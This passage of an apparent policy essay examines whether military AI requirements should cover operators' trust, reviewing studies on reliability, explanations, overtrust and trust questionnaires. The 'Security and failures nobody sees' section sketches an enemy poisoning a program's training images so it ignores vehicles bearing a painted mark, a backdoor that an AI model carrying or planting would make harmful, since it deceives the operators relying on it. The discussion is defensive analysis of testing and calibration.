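This approach avoids the vagueness of "trust", but the assurance case still involves people. The claim about analysts rejecting wrong markings depends on the analysts as much as on the program. If the first two premises of the outcome view ruled out every requirement that depends on people, they would rule out this claim too.

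### Whether a requirement can depend on people

Guides to writing requirements support the first premise. LSU's *Writing Requirements* (2022), a teaching module on space systems, says that a requirement must be needed, verifiable and attainable. The University of Waterloo's *Requirements Writing Cheat Sheet* advises students to write "the system shall" and not "the user shall". "Analysts shall trust the program" breaks this rule, and the rule is sensible because a supplier has no authority over the analysts.

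But a supplier can also build, and a tester can verify, things that depend partly on the user. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum flight crew* (2014), a US rule for large aircraft, requires a minimum crew that is "sufficient for safe operation", considering the workload on individual crew members and how easily they can operate the controls. Workload is a task's demands relative to a person's capacity, so the same cockpit can overload one pilot and not another.

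Verifying this is difficult. The FAA's *AC 25.1523-1* (1993), its guidance on the rule, describes methods of evaluating workload as "far less straightforward" than the rest of the assessment, and notes that they usually dominate the decision on crew size. For small aircraft, the FAA's *AC 23.1523* (2005) includes rating scales and forms for collecting pilots' opinions. The FAA therefore accepts evidence about people, including their own reports, when it decides whether to certify an aircraft. The rule requires a combination of aircraft and crew in which the workload is compatible with safe operation, but it doesn't require pilots to find the work easy.

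Military testers also measure such things. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a test roadmap from Tate's own institute, recommends that testers measure at least usability, workload and trust. To find out whether an AI system reduces workload, for example, they would probably have to compare operators' workload with and without it.

Workload is a closer parallel to trust than usability is, because it can be too high or too low. Overloaded operators drop tasks, including supervising the machine, while operators with too little to do get bored and stop paying attention. Testers already have to look for an acceptable range of workload, as they would with trust.

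The parallel is weaker in one respect, because the right amount of trust varies with the task and the conditions. A fixed target, such as 80 out of 100 on a questionnaire, would therefore make no sense. Testers would have to measure both the program's performance and the analysts' trust in it, once in fog and again in clear weather. People who are asked whether they trust a system commonly answer "It depends," so Porter and colleagues recommend measuring trust separately for each task and condition.

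Researchers have proposed more than 60 surveys of trust in machines, but these vary widely in proven reliability and validity, according to *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024). Razin, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Alexander, of the Pentagon's operational test office, still conclude that trust can be measured.

Work on common methods has begun. According to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the Pentagon established a centre in 2023 for measuring calibrated trust, and an Army laboratory has the task of developing test standards for AI-enabled weapons. The first premise is therefore a good reason to reject a trust requirement that has no agreed measure, but not to reject all trust requirements.

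The second premise is also true. Assaad describes trust as subjective and writes that "we all experience trust differently". For testers, though, variation between people is mainly a statistical problem. A requirement could, for example, call for at least 90% of a random sample of trained analysts to show trust within an agreed range during a trial.

| Share of all trained analysts within the range | Chance of passing with 10 analysts (at least 9 must succeed) | Chance of passing with 40 analysts (at least 36 must succeed) |
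|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 91% | 95% |

A design that suits only 70% of the workforce would pass about one in seven trials with ten analysts, but almost none with forty. Testers can therefore verify the requirement even though people differ, but those differences make the test more expensive, especially if it has to be repeated in several conditions.

### Trust that changes while the system stays the same

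The Boeing 737 Max's return to service illustrates the third premise. Having the crew's relatives on the first flight may have raised passengers' trust, but it didn't change the aircraft. Razin and Alexander list other influences on how people picture a system, including the brand's reputation, people's training, and their experience of similar technology.

Razin and Alexander also describe a case in which training contributed to deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot missile-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. They write that the operators had the time and means to recognise that the tracks were not missiles and to stop the engagement, but did not because their training had taught them to trust the system instead of questioning unusual reports. Many factors contributed, but different training could have changed the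 operators' trust without any change to the missiles or software.

The fact that trust can change while the equipment stays the same does not rule it out as a requirement. Buyers already specify availability, which can change in the same way. If a system runs for 390 hours between failures and late deliveries of spare parts lengthen recovery from 10 hours to 40, its availability falls from 97.5% to about 91%. To account for this, a buyer can state what spares and maintenance staff the supplier may assume. A requirement about operators could likewise specify their training and what they will have been told about the system.

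Such conditions would not solve the whole problem. After a force accepts a system, a rumour about an accident could reduce crews' trust in it, and nobody could fairly blame the supplier. The supplier can control the interface, the information it shows and perhaps the training material. Instructors and commanders control much of the rest. The third premise therefore supports a limit on what a contract can require.

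The premise is also a reason for a force to pay attention to trust. If training, rumour and reputation can move operators' trust away from what a system deserves, tests of the system alone will not detect the mismatch. Tate adds that a force cannot leave the whole matter until after fielding, because the machine's side of the interaction is in its hardware and software, and later changes to training or the interface generally cannot repair a bad design.

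### Correct use under another name

Tate's third criterion makes operators' behaviour part of the definition of a trustworthy system. An analyst who switches the vehicle-finder off after one false alarm, or who accepts every marking in fog, is not employing it correctly. Tate notes that the human-machine team's performance often depends on how inclined the operator is to rely on the machine, which Tate equates with "operator trust". Anyone who tests the third criterion will have to observe much of what supporters of a trust requirement want to know.

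Razin and Alexander restate Tate's definition as two criteria. The second is that the intended operators are *able* to deploy the system correctly, whereas Tate requires that they dependably *will*. The analyst who switched the program off was able to use it, so the program could meet Razin and Alexander's criterion and fail Tate's. Testers can check the weaker criterion by giving operators a task and seeing whether they can do it with the system, but to check Tate's they also have to find out what operators do when they have a choice.

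A defender of the outcome view could correctly reply that Tate's criterion concerns what people do, and that testers can check it without asking about attitudes. But this reply moves the defender towards the third position in the debate, which requires appropriate reliance. Tate reaches a similar conclusion, calling for discussion of "assured trustworthiness and appropriate reliance" in place of trust. A force that adopted Tate's definition would have to go beyond the usual tests of the five properties. Trials of understandability might show that analysts can predict the program's next marking, and trials of controllability might show that they can switch it off, but neither would show that they do so at the right times.

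Tate also rejects the fourth premise, that warranted trust follows once developers have shown the five properties to the right people. Tate argues that each important kind of trust needs deliberate action beyond design and testing, and that giving people data does not automatically produce appropriate trust. Tate still opposes a trust requirement, but because the word "trust" is vague, covering several groups with different needs, and because more precise claims are available.

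*IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021) comes closer to the fourth premise. In its model, a system must have seven characteristics to gain and keep its human partner's trust: intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. But the model makes these characteristics necessary for trust, while the outcome view needs its five properties to be sufficient. For example, a program might have to be secure before analysts will trust it, but security might not be enough to earn their trust.

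The fourth premise also becomes true by definition if "the right people" means those who respond to good evidence by trusting as much as they should. Warranted trust, in Jacovi and Miller's sense, would then always follow, but a force would learn nothing about its own crews. To be useful, the premise has to be a prediction about ordinary trained operators, which experiments can test.

The first three premises are true, but they are not enough to establish the outcome view. They count against ordering operators to trust a system, setting one fixed level of trust for all conditions, and holding a supplier responsible for everything that affects a crew's attitude. They still allow a requirement that applies to the system and its trained operators together, as the rule on flight crews shows. Whether such a requirement would add anything to the five properties depends on the fourth premise.

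## Does trust follow from the five properties?

According to the fourth premise of the outcome view, ordinary trained operators will trust a system about as much as it deserves once developers have shown them the five properties. This is true only if trust rises and falls with each property and these changes bring it closer to what the system deserves. The evidence fits this prediction best for reliability, though even reliability is only loosely linked to trust. It fits less well for understandability, because explanations often lead people to accept wrong answers along with right ones. The evidence on controllability is indirect, and there is little evidence on security.

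Most of the experiments used students or paid online volunteers, not trained crews, and none of them tested all five properties together.

### Reliability

The main evidence on reliability comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) found 29 studies of trust in robots. Ten had usable correlations and eleven had usable comparisons between groups.

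In the two experiments that varied a robot's performance, people with the better robot reported more trust, by an average of 0.71 standard deviations (*d* = 0.71). The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone with the better robot would report more trust than someone with the worse one in about 69 of every 100 random pairs, and less in the other 31.

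Other studies report a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) extended the work from robots to automation in general. The last two columns of the table give its correlations and those of Hancock and colleagues in plainer terms, again assuming bell curves.

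| What the researchers compared with trust | *r* | Share of the variation in trust it accounts for | Chance that someone in the upper half on this factor is also in the upper half on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance (2011) | 0.34 | 12% | 61% |
| Characteristics of the people (2011) | 0.09 | 1% | 53% |
| Characteristics of the automation (2016) | 0.41 | 17% | 63% |
| Characteristics of the people (2016) | 0.16 | 3% | 55% |

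If there were no link, the last column would show 50%. By the usual convention in psychology, a correlation of 0.40 counts as large, but it leaves 84% of the variation in trust unexplained. The average is also a poor guide to any particular system. Chance differences between samples explained only about 3% of the variation in results among the five studies averaged in the first row, so performance must have mattered much more in some of them than in others.

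The 2011 results fit the outcome view, because trust seemed to depend on the robot and hardly at all on the people. Hancock and colleagues cautioned that few studies had looked at the people, and later results were less favourable to that view. In the group comparisons that Schaefer and colleagues pooled, characteristics of people had nearly as large an effect (0.49) as characteristics of the automation (0.53). According to McGrath and colleagues, a 2021 meta-analysis on AI by Kaplan and colleagues found that performance and reliability had a large influence on trust, which also depended on users' expertise and culture, the level of risk, and how long the team had worked together. None of the five properties covers these additional factors. Hancock, who worked on both the 2011 and 2021 analyses, called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" in slides for a 2021 workshop.

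More recent evidence is similar but covers a broader outcome, acceptance of AI, which includes both favourable attitudes and the decision to use it. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people. It found that an AI system's capability significantly affected acceptance, but so did how human the system seemed.

Trust is therefore only loosely related to reliability. The correlations may understate the relationship, because people in nearly all the robot studies reported their trust only once, after a single interaction. Operators who use a system for months see much more of how it performs.

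These figures also concern the level of trust, not its calibration. Trust can rise with reliability and still have what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that a large drop in accuracy barely reduces trust.

### Understandability

From 2017 to 2021, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI so that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. In the terms of the table above, that is a 56% chance. They call the link moderate in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use.

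A weak correlation may not be a problem. Razin and Alexander point out that a transparent system that performs poorly should *lower* people's trust. Explanations are useful if they help people rely on a system appropriately, and testing this requires an experiment that includes both correct and incorrect outputs.

Bansal and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment with three tasks in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Online volunteers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Some volunteers saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the answer.

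On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding an explanation, in any style, brought no statistically significant gain on any of the three tasks.

These totals combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on that task and learned to rely on the AI less. The volunteers found out after every review whether they had been right, but operators in the field often don't.

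The confidence score gave people a better reason to doubt particular answers. In each set of 50 reviews, 7 of the AI's 25 less confident answers were wrong, compared with 1 of the 25 more confident ones.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed the choices of 199 online volunteers, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and replace it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained the replacements it suggested. Volunteers who saw its suggestions straight away found the right ingredient 56% of the time, compared with 42% for those without AI. On the meals that the AI got wrong, however, only 8% of the first group's choices were right, compared with 49% without AI. The explanations did not prevent this harm, but the experiment cannot show how much of it they caused, because no group saw suggestions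 without explanations.

These two experiments predate the language models now in use, which can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested such justifications on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, without feedback, with help from a language model that was right on four of them. The researchers varied whether the model's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

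| What came with the model's answer | Agreed with it when it was right | Agreed with it when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They also made people more confident in their own final answers, even when the model was wrong (from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale). Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, although people opened a link in only about 28% of cases. The participants did badly overall partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

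Kim and colleagues produced the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. Three of the twelve were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A more capable model would probably make fewer such mistakes, leaving readers fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

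Many models also show users their step-by-step reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when its reasoning contained errors. People who flagged an error reported much lower trust, but those who missed it trusted the model about as much as if the reasoning had been sound. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that reasoning traces and summaries of them can both make wrong answers harder for users to detect.

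Sometimes the content of an explanation has little effect on trust. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of how it worked did little to change their view of the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed that researchers, rather than a company, had built it.

A defender of the outcome view could reply that these explanations failed to make the systems understandable, so the experiments tested the wrong thing. A person who understood the meal program would know that it sometimes overlooks an ingredient, and would check for that. This is a fair reply, and it means that a force should be careful about accepting good scores for the explanations themselves as evidence of understandability, because it could approve a system whose explanations mislead its operators. Trials in which operators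 predict the system's errors would be a better test.

On the present evidence, trust tracks explainability only weakly, and explanations that raise trust often don't improve calibration.

### Controllability

In all these experiments on advice, people had complete control because the AI could only make suggestions. Many still followed it when it was wrong. In the meal experiment, volunteers who were shown the AI's suggestions immediately chose the same wrong ingredient as the AI in 64% of the cases where it erred. The Patriot crews of 2003 could also have stopped the engagements that killed three friendly aircrew, but did not.

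The power to override a system is therefore not enough to make people override it at the right times. These studies also don't show whether having that power changes how much people trust the system, because none of them compared people who had it with people who didn't. To find out, testers could give two groups of operators the same unmanned vehicle, one group with an abort command and the other without, and compare their trust and their willingness to send the vehicle out.

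An abort command might reassure operators and make them readier to use the vehicle, but it might not increase their trust in it. Trust, as Mayer and colleagues define it, does not depend on being able to control the other party. Operators who sent the vehicle out only because they could stop it would be relying on the abort command, and might trust the vehicle itself no more than before.

There is some evidence that trust, in turn, affects how people use controls. Hancock and colleagues cite research showing that the less people trust a robot, the sooner they intervene. An operator who trusts a vehicle too much may therefore be slow to use an abort command that works perfectly.

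### Safety and visible failures

If trust tracked safety, it would fall after people saw a system fail. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a staged fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove round in circles. While each volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The marked doorway they had come in through was in a different direction.

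The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that all 26 people in its main experiment followed a robot during an emergency, although half of them had just seen it perform badly. The research involved 42 volunteers, most of them college students. Some saw the robot stop moving and heard from an experimenter that it had broken down, but they still followed it. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

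The experiment was small. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had performed badly, a group of 13 would contain no refusals about 5% of the time. The experiment also measured reliance, and the volunteers may have relied on the robot for reasons other than trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered, including that the volunteers may have known they were in no real danger or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

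In earlier computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people had instead distrusted a robot that had made mistakes. A force that tested trust only in a calm simulation could therefore be misled. Six years after the staged fire, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) described the influence of several factors as still speculative, including people's prior attitudes to automation and the cause of the emergency. The researchers were developing a virtual-reality version because realistic emergencies are difficult to stage.

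Soldiers in Iraq reacted very differently to a robot called SWORD, which the US military deployed in 2007 to support combat operations. Hancock and colleagues report that it was fully operational but that soldiers never used it in the field. Malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, so the soldiers did not trust it to behave safely. They had time to decide and could do the job without the robot, while the students had only a few seconds to decide in a smoke-filled hallway.

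People also differ in how they respond to errors. Razin and Alexander describe a common bias in which people expect automation to be nearly perfect and then won't forgive its mistakes. An operator with this bias would trust a new system too much at first and might abandon it after one mishap, even if its overall safety record was good.

People's trust in one function of a system can also spread to another. In the 1991 Gulf War, 28 American soldiers died when the Patriot system failed to engage an incoming missile, and repeated close calls with friendly aircraft were reported. The Army and its main contractor nevertheless praised the system's success against missiles. That record was a reason to believe the Patriot could hit missiles, but it was no evidence that it would spare friendly aircraft. Army tests before the 2003 invasion included only a few aircraft intercepts and hundreds of simulated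 aircraft tracks, whereas friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war.

These cases suggest that trust follows safety loosely at best. People can lose trust in a machine after a visible malfunction or keep trusting it, depending on how much pressure they are under and whether they have an alternative. Neither reaction shows that their trust was well calibrated, because both groups seem to have treated the machine as either wholly dependable or wholly useless.

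### Security and failures nobody sees

Operators may see no sign of a successful attack. Suppose an enemy tampers with the vehicle-finding program's training images so that it ignores any vehicle with a certain painted mark. The program would work as well as before in every trial without the mark, so the analysts would go on trusting it, even though the enemy could hide vehicles from it by painting the mark on them. Good security is just as hard to see, since a well-protected program looks the same on the screen as a vulnerable one.

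There is little direct evidence on trust after hidden attacks. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems. Most of those studies took place in laboratories, and the review did not cover cybersecurity or measures of safety.

The closest evidence is from *Critical or Compliant?*, in which people who missed a flaw in a model's reasoning kept nearly all their trust in the model. An attacker would try to cause errors that are even harder to spot, so trust might not fall after a real attack until someone discovered the damage.

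Operators can adjust their trust to a system's security if they receive information about it, such as a security team's report of tampering or a system warning that sensor data look abnormal. But their trust would then follow what they are told, whether or not it was accurate, and a false assurance could keep them using a compromised program. Without such information, there is no reason to expect trust to track security, so showing that a system is secure would not by itself give operators calibrated trust.

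### Whether more trust brings better calibration

These loose links matter to the outcome view because people who trust a system more do not necessarily use it better. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked volunteers how much they trusted the AI's suggestions. Those who reported more trust were more likely to follow the AI when it picked out the wrong ingredient, but not significantly more likely to follow it when it picked out the right one. For the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement, trust had no significant link with reliance, whether the AI was right or wrong.

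In the same experiment, designs meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion also improved calibration without raising trust. One design showed the AI's suggestion only on request, another required people to decide first, and another made them wait 30 seconds. Volunteers using these designs followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time instead of 64%. Their average trust was 3.72 out of 5 instead of 3.91, but the difference was not significant. The AI was equally accurate and gave the same explanations throughout. The designs were only a partial remedy, because on meals the AI got wrong, people using them found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI.

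How much people like a system is also a poor guide to how accurate their decisions will be when they use it. On the beer reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of people who saw explanations written by an expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the group that saw explanations did not make significantly more accurate decisions.

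A developer can therefore raise trust without making a system more trustworthy. In the 2021 slides, Hancock noted that the trust model built from the meta-analyses could increase trust "even in malevolent systems".

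## How trust in human-machine teams is measured

If operators' trust in a system does not reliably follow from the five properties, a force that wants to know how much they trust it has to measure that trust. Researchers can ask operators about their trust, record how they use the system, or record physical signals such as heart rate. Razin and Alexander recommend combining these methods, because a questionnaire captures only what people are aware of, and people may act in ways that don't match their answers.

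Questionnaires are by far the most common method. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI this way. But researchers do not agree on which questionnaire to use. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) reviewed 173 experiments on trust in machines and found 62 different questionnaires. In a third of the experiments, the researchers had developed their own. About a quarter of the 62 questionnaires had no published evidence of quality, and another quarter had only a single statistic as evidence.

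### The scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used questionnaire in 2000. It contains twelve statements about a system, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five of the statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and the rest are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system".

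To get a single score, researchers reverse the negative ratings by subtracting each from 8, and average all twelve. Suppose an analyst rates the vehicle-finding program 2 on each of the five negative statements and 5 on each of the seven positive ones. Each negative rating becomes 6, so the score is (5 × 6 + 7 × 5)/12, or about 5.4.

Jian and colleagues developed the statements by narrowing 176 words related to trust down to 30 and grouping them by how closely people associated them. Razin and Feigh point out that only 30 students took part in this step, and that the final statements follow the groups for trust between people, although researchers use the scale for machines. The words grouped differently when the students thought about machines. "Integrity", for example, no longer went with "honor", perhaps because a machine's integrity means soundness rather than virtue. Words such as "competence"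 and "predictability" dropped out because people's feelings about them were neutral or mixed. A force would probably care more about a drone's competence and predictability than about whether it seems underhanded.

The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, lists the original paper as meeting 6 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. The paper did not define trust or report any test of the finished scale's reliability or validity.

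For a questionnaire, reliability means consistency. Researchers usually check whether people answer related questions in similar ways, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, it depends on the number of questions, *k*, and the average correlation between pairs of questions, *r*:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. They also recommend keeping it below 0.95, because a higher value suggests that the questions repeat each other. Alpha also rises with the number of questions. If the average correlation between questions is 0.4, three questions give an alpha of 0.67 and twelve give 0.89. Later studies of the Jian scale have generally found values above 0.85.

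A questionnaire is valid if it measures what its users think it measures, and a high Cronbach's alpha does not establish this. For example, twelve questions about whether a drone looks impressive could have a high alpha without measuring trust.

Scharowski and colleagues tested whether the Jian scale validly measures trust in AI, using 1,485 participants in the United States. Each person watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and badly in the other. In the videos of bad performance, the chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

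| What people watched | Average of the seven positive ratings (trust) | Average of the five negative ratings (distrust) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot giving right answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot giving wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car driving safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car seeming to endanger a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The scale clearly separated good systems from bad ones, but the differences between them were extreme. A tester is more likely to face a program that finds 88% of vehicles when the specification requires 90%.

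The same experiment gave evidence against combining all twelve ratings into one score. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because the two were almost perfectly opposed in their data (a correlation of about −0.95). Scharowski and colleagues compared a one-factor model, in which a single attitude explains all the answers, with a two-factor model that separates trust and distrust. The two-factor model fit better, scoring 0.103 on an index of misfit compared with 0.157 for the one-factor model, but both missed the target of below 0.06. They recommend reporting separate averages for trust and distrust.

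A single score can hide a difference that matters to a commander. An analyst who gives 6 to every statement, positive and negative, finds the program dependable but is also very wary of it, and gets 4.3. Another, who gives 4 to the positive statements and 3 to the negative ones, seems to have no strong views and gets 4.4. The wary analyst might check every marking, while the other might check hardly any.

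The scale may also produce scores that are too high. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original version skews answers towards positive ratings. They counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The imbalance between positive and negative statements may contribute to the bias. A careless respondent who gives 7 to everything contradicts themselves but still scores 4.5, above the midpoint of 4. A constant bias would have little effect on a comparison between two versions of a program, but it would make a fixed pass mark easier to reach.

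*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that rewording a scale can easily undo its validation. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they use, for example by replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence". Few then check whether the altered version still works. A force that replaced "the system" with "the drone" would therefore have to test the new version before using it to judge a supplier.

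### A questionnaire for defence testing

Wojton, Porter and colleagues published the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, in 2020 because they saw no standard measure of trust for the military or the public. The test comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Tate works. People rate nine statements, and scores run from 1 to 7.

Respondents use four of the statements to rate how well they understand what the system should do, its capabilities, its limitations, and how it carries out tasks. The other five concern performance, including whether the system behaves consistently, helps respondents achieve their goals, and rarely surprises them.

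TOAST is a multi-factor scale because it gives separate scores for understanding and performance. Razin and Alexander explain that a single-factor scale can show whether someone trusts a system, while a multi-factor scale can also help show why. If analysts rate the vehicle-finder's performance high but their own understanding of it low, better training may help. If they understand it well but rate its performance low, the developers should probably look at the program first.

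Wojton and colleagues tested TOAST on a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one. The answers showed the same two factors in both samples, and the scores predicted people's scores on related measures. This is better evidence than most trust questionnaires have. Razin and Feigh found that only 17% of studies with single-factor questionnaires reported testing both reliability and validity, compared with 54% of studies with multi-factor ones.

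TOAST still has limits as evidence for a requirement. The understanding score measures whether people *believe* they understand the system. An analyst who wrongly thinks the vehicle-finder works in fog could rate their understanding of its limitations as 7, and only a quiz or a trial in fog would reveal the error. In addition, all nine statements are favourable, so a person who agrees with everything gets the highest possible score.

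None of the statements in TOAST mentions danger or what the respondent stands to lose. The statement about feeling comfortable relying on the system's information comes closest to expressing a willingness to depend on the system. TOAST therefore mainly measures what Wisniewski and colleagues call perceived trustworthiness.

A scale can also fail to measure vulnerability even when its definition of trust includes it. Körber's 19-item Trust in Automation questionnaire defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) marks the questionnaire down because its final questions do not capture that definition.

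### Recording what operators do

Testers can avoid some of these problems by recording how operators use a system. The simplest measures are the acceptance rate (the share of outputs that operators accept) and the override rate (the share they reject or change). Neither is enough to determine whether operators rely on the system appropriately, as the earlier example of the jammed aid showed.

Testers therefore need two separate rates:

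over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Suppose two analysts each review 200 markings from the vehicle-finder, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Right markings accepted, out of 180 | 171 | 179 |
| Wrong markings accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 91.5% | 91.5% |
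| Under-reliance | 5% | 0.6% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 20% |

The two analysts have the same acceptance rate, but A accepts three times as many wrong markings as B. In a field trial, testers will know which markings were wrong if they place their own vehicles and decoys on a range.

Accepting an output also doesn't prove that someone relied on it, because they might have reached the same answer alone. Testers can ask analysts to judge each image first, then show them the program's marking and count how often they change their minds. Suppose that, of the 20 images the program got wrong, A had already made the same mistake on 5 and then switched to the program's answer on 7 of the other 15. A's over-reliance by this stricter measure is 7/15, or 47%, instead of 60%. However, deciding first can itself make people less likely to follow wrong advice, as Buçinca and colleagues found in the meal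 experiment. The test may therefore understate over-reliance if analysts in service see the marking straight away.

For a system that acts by itself, testers can measure how long an operator takes to intervene. The clock should start when an attentive operator could first notice that something is wrong. Testers also have to report how many operators never intervene. If six of ten operators stop a wandering vehicle after an average of 4 seconds and the other four let it drive on, the 4-second average leaves out those four.

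Another measure is how often operators check the system, for example by opening the original drone image. Frequent checking may indicate distrust, but the operator's instructions may also require it. Razin and Feigh describe work on trust in air-traffic control systems which indicated that monitoring is not simply the opposite of trust. A controller can trust a system and still watch it closely because a collision would be serious.

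Every behavioural measure of trust has the same difficulty, since people also rely on systems they do not trust. One reason is lack of time, and *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) adds boredom and tasks that are too strenuous to do alone. Scharowski and colleagues argue that studies which measure only behaviour do not genuinely measure trust. This is not a problem for a force that wants to require appropriate reliance, because the requirement would cover behaviour.

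### Signals from the body

Physiological measures are attractive because they can run continuously without interrupting the operator. Cameras can track gaze and pupil size, chest sensors can record heart rate and small variations in the time between beats, and scalp electrodes can record the brain's electrical activity. Researchers studying human-machine teams have found correlations between trust and all of these, as well as breathing rate and how descriptively people speak.

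Bodily signals such as eye movement and heart rate can show when an operator's state changed. If a drone operator's eyes jump to the raw video each time the target-recognition software marks a vehicle near a village, testers can see a pattern that an end-of-day questionnaire might miss. But no bodily signal is specific to trust. Heart rate also rises with effort, fear and exercise, pupils respond to light, and muscle movement disturbs recordings of brain activity. An operator may stare at a display because they doubt it, because it is interesting, or because it is badly designed.

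DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, took this approach with pilots. It aimed to have AI fly a fighter's close-range manoeuvres while the pilot managed the wider battle. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted an L-29 training jet with sensors to record pilots' physical responses. In early flights, a safety pilot in the front seat flew the manoeuvres, so that to the pilot in the back, the AI seemed to be in control. The researchers wanted to compare how much time the pilot in the back spent on a battle-management task with how much they looked out of the window to check on the AI.

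This is a sensible measure, because a pilot who constantly watches the AI cannot do the job the AI is supposed to make possible, but it is hard to interpret. Pilots learn to look outside for other aircraft, and hard turns raise the heart rate whoever is flying. Researchers could partly address this by flying the same manoeuvres while telling the pilot that a human is in control. If the pilot looked outside twice as often when they believed AI was flying, the difference would probably reflect their attitude to the AI. It would not show whether that attitude was justified, which depends on how well the AI flies.

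### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Trust questionnaires would be more useful to testers if people with higher scores relied on a system more. The evidence for this link looks strong in studies that ask people what they would do, but much weaker in studies that observe their behavior.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes two studies, each with 270 Americans, who read short descriptions of AI applications such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. They filled in the Jian scale and rated how much they agreed with statements about what they would do, such as follow the system's recommendation. The researchers predicted these intentions from people's age, gender, education, general tendency to trust, the quality of the system described, and trust score. Together, these factors accounted for more than 70% of the variation in intentions for every application.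 In the first study, the trust score was the only significant predictor once it was added to the model.

But people answered both sets of questions in one sitting, about a system they had only read about. Someone who has just rated a car as dependable is likely to say they would use it, if only to be consistent.

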